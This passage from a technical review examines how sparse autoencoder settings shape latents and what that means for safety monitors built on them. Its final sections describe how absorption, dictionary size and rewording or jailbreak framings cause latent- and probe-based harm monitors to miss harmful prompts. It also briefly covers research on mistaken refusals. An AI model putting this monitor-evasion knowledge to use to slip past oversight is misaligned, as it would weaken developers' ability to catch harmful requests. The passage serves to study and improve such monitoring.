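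Mistaken refusals may also be partly separate from justified ones. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for mistaken refusals in Gemma by comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. Its similarity to the direction for justified refusals was only about 0.10. If the two are separate in practice, a developer could reduce over-blocking without making the model more willing to help with crimes. So far the evidence is only geometric, and the direction for mistaken refusals was less stable. Repeated estimates of it had a similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for justified refusals.

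## How the settings of a sparse autoencoder decide the size of its features

Joad and colleagues ranked the latents of sparse autoencoders to find the ones behind refusal, and researchers at OpenAI used latents to look for a misaligned persona. Such searches can find only the latents that an autoencoder has learned, and two choices made in training largely determine how broad those latents are.

### Dictionary size and the sparsity penalty

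An SAE rewrites an activation x as x̂, a sum of a few latents' directions. Its encoder works out how strongly each latent is active:

f = σ(Wx + c)

W is a matrix of learned weights, c is a learned constant, and σ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus the penalty λS(f), where S usually counts the active latents or adds up their activations. The trainer chooses only m, the number of latents, and λ, the strength of the penalty. In a common variant called TopK, the trainer fixes how many latents can be active at once instead of choosing λ.

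Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, all with the same penalty. The table shows five of them. The last column is the dictionary size divided by the number of active latents, so a higher number means that an average latent is active less often.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Average latent is active on |
|---|---|---|---|
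| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 1 token in 22 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 1 in 39 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 1 in 140 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 1 in 1,159 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1 in 2,239 |

The number of active latents hardly changes while the dictionary grows 128-fold, so the latents must become much more selective. The first doubling of the dictionary cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%. The error was still falling at the largest size, so it doesn't show an obvious place to stop.

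### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, a broad latent often divides into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B that had separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a simple classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split if an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

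Splitting is manageable, because a developer who wants every word starting with "L" can use both latents. Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, one latent looked like a detector for tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", which had its own latent.

The model could still name the first letter of "short". The "short" latent pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction and was active about five times as strongly as the main latent usually was, so it supplied about as much of that direction as the main latent usually did. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by removing each latent's contribution in turn. Removing the "short" latent's contribution had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of that latent, removing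 the rest had no significant effect.

The cause is the same reduction in penalty that favours compound latents such as "toxin in a laboratory". Suppose one latent stands for "toxin" and another for the details that set ricin apart. Reconstructing the activation for ricin then takes both, with a penalty of 2λ. If the ricin latent also includes the toxin direction, it can reconstruct the activation on its own, with a penalty of λ. The toxin latent is then active for abrin but not for ricin. This change lowers the penalty by λ whenever ricin comes up and adds no error, so even a tiny λ favours it.

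Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made a specific feature, present in 5% of cases, occur only alongside a general one, present in 25%. The latent for the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases where the general feature occurred.

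They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) describe two further problems in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They trained SAEs on sentences where GPT-2 Small must work out which of two people receives an object. The SAEs spread the order of the two names over many latents with no clear interpretation, even though there are only two possible orders. When an activation contained two relevant facts, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger signal, even if the difference was small. If a request's topic produces a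 larger signal than its intent, an SAE could learn detailed latents for poisons and none for wanting to poison someone.

### Swapping latents between dictionaries

A larger SAE might only divide the same information more finely than a smaller one, or it might contain information that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues distinguished these cases by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added new information, and if it got worse, the latent had duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, so the combined SAE was counting it twice.

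Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, and more similar ones usually harmed it. In Gemma 2 2B, where they compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was about 0.4.

The GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in the SAE half its size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on text where that latent was active than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher. Adding all 657 unmatched latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

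Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and if one has no latent for a particular harm, the model may still have the concept. Even the largest dictionary may be incomplete, because the method can only reveal gaps in a dictionary by comparing it with a larger one.

### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. To find the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and represented each original latent with about four of them.

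The parts of the "Einstein" latent included scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". A latent for rugby split into sports, Ireland and words starting with "R", and one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check the parts, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

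So latents in a large dictionary can often be broken into parts, but those parts are not clearly more basic than the latents themselves. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original directions, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from other latents is missing from its list of parts. Somebody also chose the meta-SAE's dictionary size, and a different size would presumably have produced different parts. The meta-SAE's latents closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

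Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several autoencoder sizes and use whichever suits the task. In their tests, the best size for detecting a concept with a single latent varied between datasets.

### When one general latent costs less than several specific ones

Dictionary size limits which latents an SAE can have, and the sparsity penalty affects which of them are worth using. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work out when a single general latent incurs a lower penalty than a set of specific ones.

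Suppose a passage compares several poisons. Each poison's direction is the sum of a shared part v, of length 1, and a specific part of length a. The specific parts are at right angles to v and to one another. If the passage mentions k poisons, its activation is

x = kv + a(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)

where each r is a specific direction scaled to length 1. An SAE can encode this in two ways. With a latent for each poison, the reconstruction is exact and k latents are active, so the loss is λk. With only a general "poison" latent, the reconstruction is kv, which leaves out all the specific parts. They are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to an error of a²k, and the loss is a²k + λ. The general latent is cheaper when

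a²k + λ < λk, or λ > a²k/(k − 1)

With a² = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.8, the losses are:

| Poisons in the passage | Specific latents | General latent | Penalty above which the general latent is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | None |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.625 |

The same SAE should therefore use separate latents when two poisons appear together and a single "poison" latent when five do. As the number of poisons, k, grows, the penalty above which the general latent gives a lower loss falls towards a², so with a penalty below 0.5 the specific latents always give the lower loss. Because the result depends on the penalty, on how distinctive the poisons are and on how many appear together, a dictionary trained on encyclopedia articles could end up with broader latents than one trained on short questions about single poisons.

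Zhang and colleagues call the switch to a general latent "absorption", but Chanin and colleagues use the word for almost the reverse, when a specific latent takes over from a general one.

The derivation also leaves out a third option. A latent for one particular combination of five poisons would reconstruct the passage exactly, with a loss of only 0.8. Dictionary size limits this option, because 16 poisons have 4,368 possible combinations of five. A very large dictionary could still include latents for the most common combinations, much like the "blue square" latent.

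### How far the threshold holds in practice

In simulated data, the switch happened at a penalty within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. This is a weak test because the simulation compared the same two quantities as the formula. Training real TopK SAEs on the simulated data is a more informative test, and 12 of 16 behaved as predicted. The other four, all with families of 16 children, kept a general latent alongside specific ones.

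Zhang and colleagues then turned to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and 50 families of everyday nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. Their preregistered test measured how often members of a family shared the same most active latent, and it required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this frequency and the predicted threshold. The correlation was instead positive, at +0.41. They traced the problem to family size, which affected both the measure and the prediction.

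They next developed a different measure, based on how closely the SAE's directions matched the parent concept compared with its children. They chose its details using the first set of families, then applied it unchanged to new families.

| Layer | Families used to develop the measure | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 |

Groups of unrelated nouns produced weaker correlations, so the second test is evidence that the formula captures something about how SAEs represent families. But the test covers only one small model, and the two layers needed different versions of the measure. It also compared different families at fixed sparsity settings, so it didn't test whether raising the penalty makes a given family switch from specific latents to a general one. Steering with a parent's direction had the same effect on the model as steering with a child's, which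 gives no reason to consider either level more natural for the model.

### Learning several levels at once

If no single size is right, an SAE could learn several. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, does this by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Its loss adds up the errors at every size:

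loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_L‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group and x̂_L uses every latent, with a limit on how many can be active. The smallest group has to work without help from specific latents, which pushes it towards general concepts and makes absorption more costly.

Zhang and colleagues' formula changes in this design. If the smallest group already supplies "poison", each specific latent removes an error of a² and adds a penalty of λ, so using it lowers the loss only when λ is below a², however many poisons there are. With the numbers used above, λ is 0.8 and a² is 0.5, so the SAE would never use the specific latents. Nesting protects the general feature, but whether the SAE also uses specific ones still depends on the penalty.

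According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026), Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduce splitting and absorption in Gemma-2-2B, but their latents can still be redundant or combine several concepts. Whoever trains the SAE still chooses the size of each nested group.

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific latents belong under which general ones. Researchers usually infer this by looking for pairs in which the specific latent is active only when the general one is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule produces false pairs. The rule placed a latent active on "Republican" and "Democrat" under a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent was weakly active on the political words. It also placed many unrelated latents under one that was active on about 20% of all tokens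 and had no clear meaning.

Cao and colleagues' alternative builds a tree during training. A child latent can be active only if its assigned parent is, and the training software periodically moves unused children to parents that need them. The parent's direction must also contribute to the child's concept, which rules out pairs like "morning" and "Republican". In GPT-2 Small, the tree design had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and produced many more pairs that passed this stricter test. The comparison favours the tree design because they trained it to pass the same test. Many of its latents were never active, and some of its pairs still failed.

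### Whether the learned hierarchies make sense

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues compared six kinds of SAE on image data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). For most kinds, they built a hierarchy based on how often latents were active together on 500,000 images, then tested it on another 500,000. They checked whether child latents were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were similar, and whether a parent was active whenever its child was.

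Even in an ordinary SAE, about a third of the latents fitted into a sensible hierarchy. But almost all the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka design that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary, and even there only the top two levels clearly differed in specificity. A design that imposed a fixed hierarchy produced child latents that were often no more specific than their parents.

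Some groupings were based more on words or appearance than on subject. One SAE put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under a single "pool" concept, probably because the image model had learned from captions. Another grouping combined angels with birds.

Grandien and colleagues also identified a gradual form of absorption, in which the parent latent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Matryoshka training reduced all-or-nothing absorption more than the gradual form. Gradual absorption could be just as damaging for a monitor with a fixed threshold, since the parent latent might activate most weakly on the most specific cases of a harm. The experiments used images, and harmful text may not behave the same way.

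### Whether two training runs find the same latents

Latents may also differ between SAEs trained with the same settings. Leask and colleagues compared the directions of latents in GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found a close match for 94% of them. Other researchers have found larger differences between identically trained SAEs, though the size of the difference depends partly on what counts as a match.

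Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three standards: whether two latents point in the same direction, whether they are active on the same text, and whether removing either one has the same effect on the model's output. They prove that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, as when one covers "poison" in medical text and the other covers it in fiction, and that latents at right angles can always be active together.

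Instead of pairing latents one to one, Suvorikova and colleagues let each latent in one dictionary match several in the other. They give every latent a share of its dictionary's total energy (the average of its squared activation) and find the cheapest way to redistribute those shares across the other dictionary. Moving energy between two latents costs

2(1 − ρ)

where ρ measures how closely their activations coincide, from 0 to 1.

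In one example, two SAEs trained from different random starts each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". Almost all of the first latent's energy (98.75%) went to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total. The second latent therefore had a larger share of its dictionary's energy and must also have covered something else, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the two are the same feature.

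In three larger models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, latents that together held 10% of the energy on neutral text accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between runs, while those holding 50% accounted for 16% to 29%. Ordinary text seldom mentions nerve agents or child abuse, so latents for them are probably in the low-energy group and may be among the least reproducible.

Martin-Linares and Ling looked directly for a stable set of latents. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. From the most general group of latents, they kept those that mattered most to the model's predictions, then trained again with these as a starting core. They repeated this for seven cycles, and 197 latents appeared in the cores of both of the last two. Only the most general group was eligible, so the other latents could be stable too. Each cycle also began with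 part of the previous core already fixed, so the result is better evidence that researchers can reuse latents than that separate runs would find the same ones.

### What a monitor built on one latent would miss

A developer might find a latent that seems to mean "harmful request" and build a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the latent is active. The SAE's settings would then affect how much harm the monitor catches, even if the developer never thought of them as safety settings.

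| Choice | Likely effect on the latent | Risk for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary | Covers several subjects, or is missing | False alarms, or no usable latent |
| Large dictionary | Splits, or loses cases to specific latents | Missed harm |
| Few latents active at once | Active only on clear cases, with gaps | Missed harm |
| Many latents active at once | Active on more text, including unrelated text | False alarms |
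| Nested or tree-structured | Keeps more of its general meaning | Weaker signal on specific cases |

The best measurements of these effects come from spelling tasks, where the right answer is never in dispute. Across the Gemma SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in sparser dictionaries, but low precision and high recall in denser ones. F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though the best setting varied by letter. No latent did as well on average as a linear probe.

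*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* gives a simple illustration of how absorption becomes missed cases.

The 2026 paper describes a latent that is active on 7 of 10 examples of its concept, while more specific latents cover the other three. The SAE as a whole still represents all 10, but a monitor that reads only the main latent misses 30% of cases. The miss rate for harmful concepts may be higher or lower, because this example is about spelling, which has sharp boundaries, unlike harm.

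Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. *ConceptGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter whose SAE has only four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Of the 134 latents that seemed informative about attacks, 131 were strongly active on prompts in a single broad category, "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". Such latents could help detect harmful prompts in general but would be little use for telling prompts about fraud from prompts about weapons. The dictionary's size may not be the only cause, because the SAE's input came from the model's first layer, which mostly reflects individual words.

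A developer can reduce misses by reading many latents, as Rathi and Radford did with 600 medical ones, but false alarms then add up. If each of 600 latents were wrongly active on 1 token in 10,000, independently of the rest, at least one would be wrongly active on about 6% of tokens. Requiring two active latents, as Rathi and Radford did, would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.2% but would miss tokens that activate only one. Somebody also has to choose the 600 latents, which is much the same task as writing a taxonomy.

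Rewording a request can change which latents are active even when its meaning stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested this with 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs from eight language models. In every SAE, adding irrelevant context or wrapping the prompt in a new format changed the latents more than small edits to words or punctuation did.

Mei and Ma then trained linear safety classifiers on all the latents of one SAE for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt and type of rewording, they selected up to 20 latents that had shifted strongly and consistently. On new rewordings, these latents accounted for 43% of the total change in latents' contributions to the classifier's score in Gemma and 56% in Llama. Correcting for a handful of unstable latents would therefore leave much of the problem. They did not test a monitor with a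 single latent, but such a monitor would have no other latents to compensate if its one latent stopped activating.

Linear probes avoid some of these problems because they read the activation directly. A probe for "starts with S" can detect "short" because the direction is still in the activation, whichever latent the SAE uses to represent it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in types of prompts absent from the training data. Partly for that reason, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

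Probes also have trouble with rewording. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested a probe trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, with a threshold that flagged only about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Among harmful prompts that the model had answered, the probe caught 72% of those with a misleading framing and 79% of those that used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals). But it also flagged 35% of harmless prompts reworded in similar ways, while the model refused only 4.5% of them.
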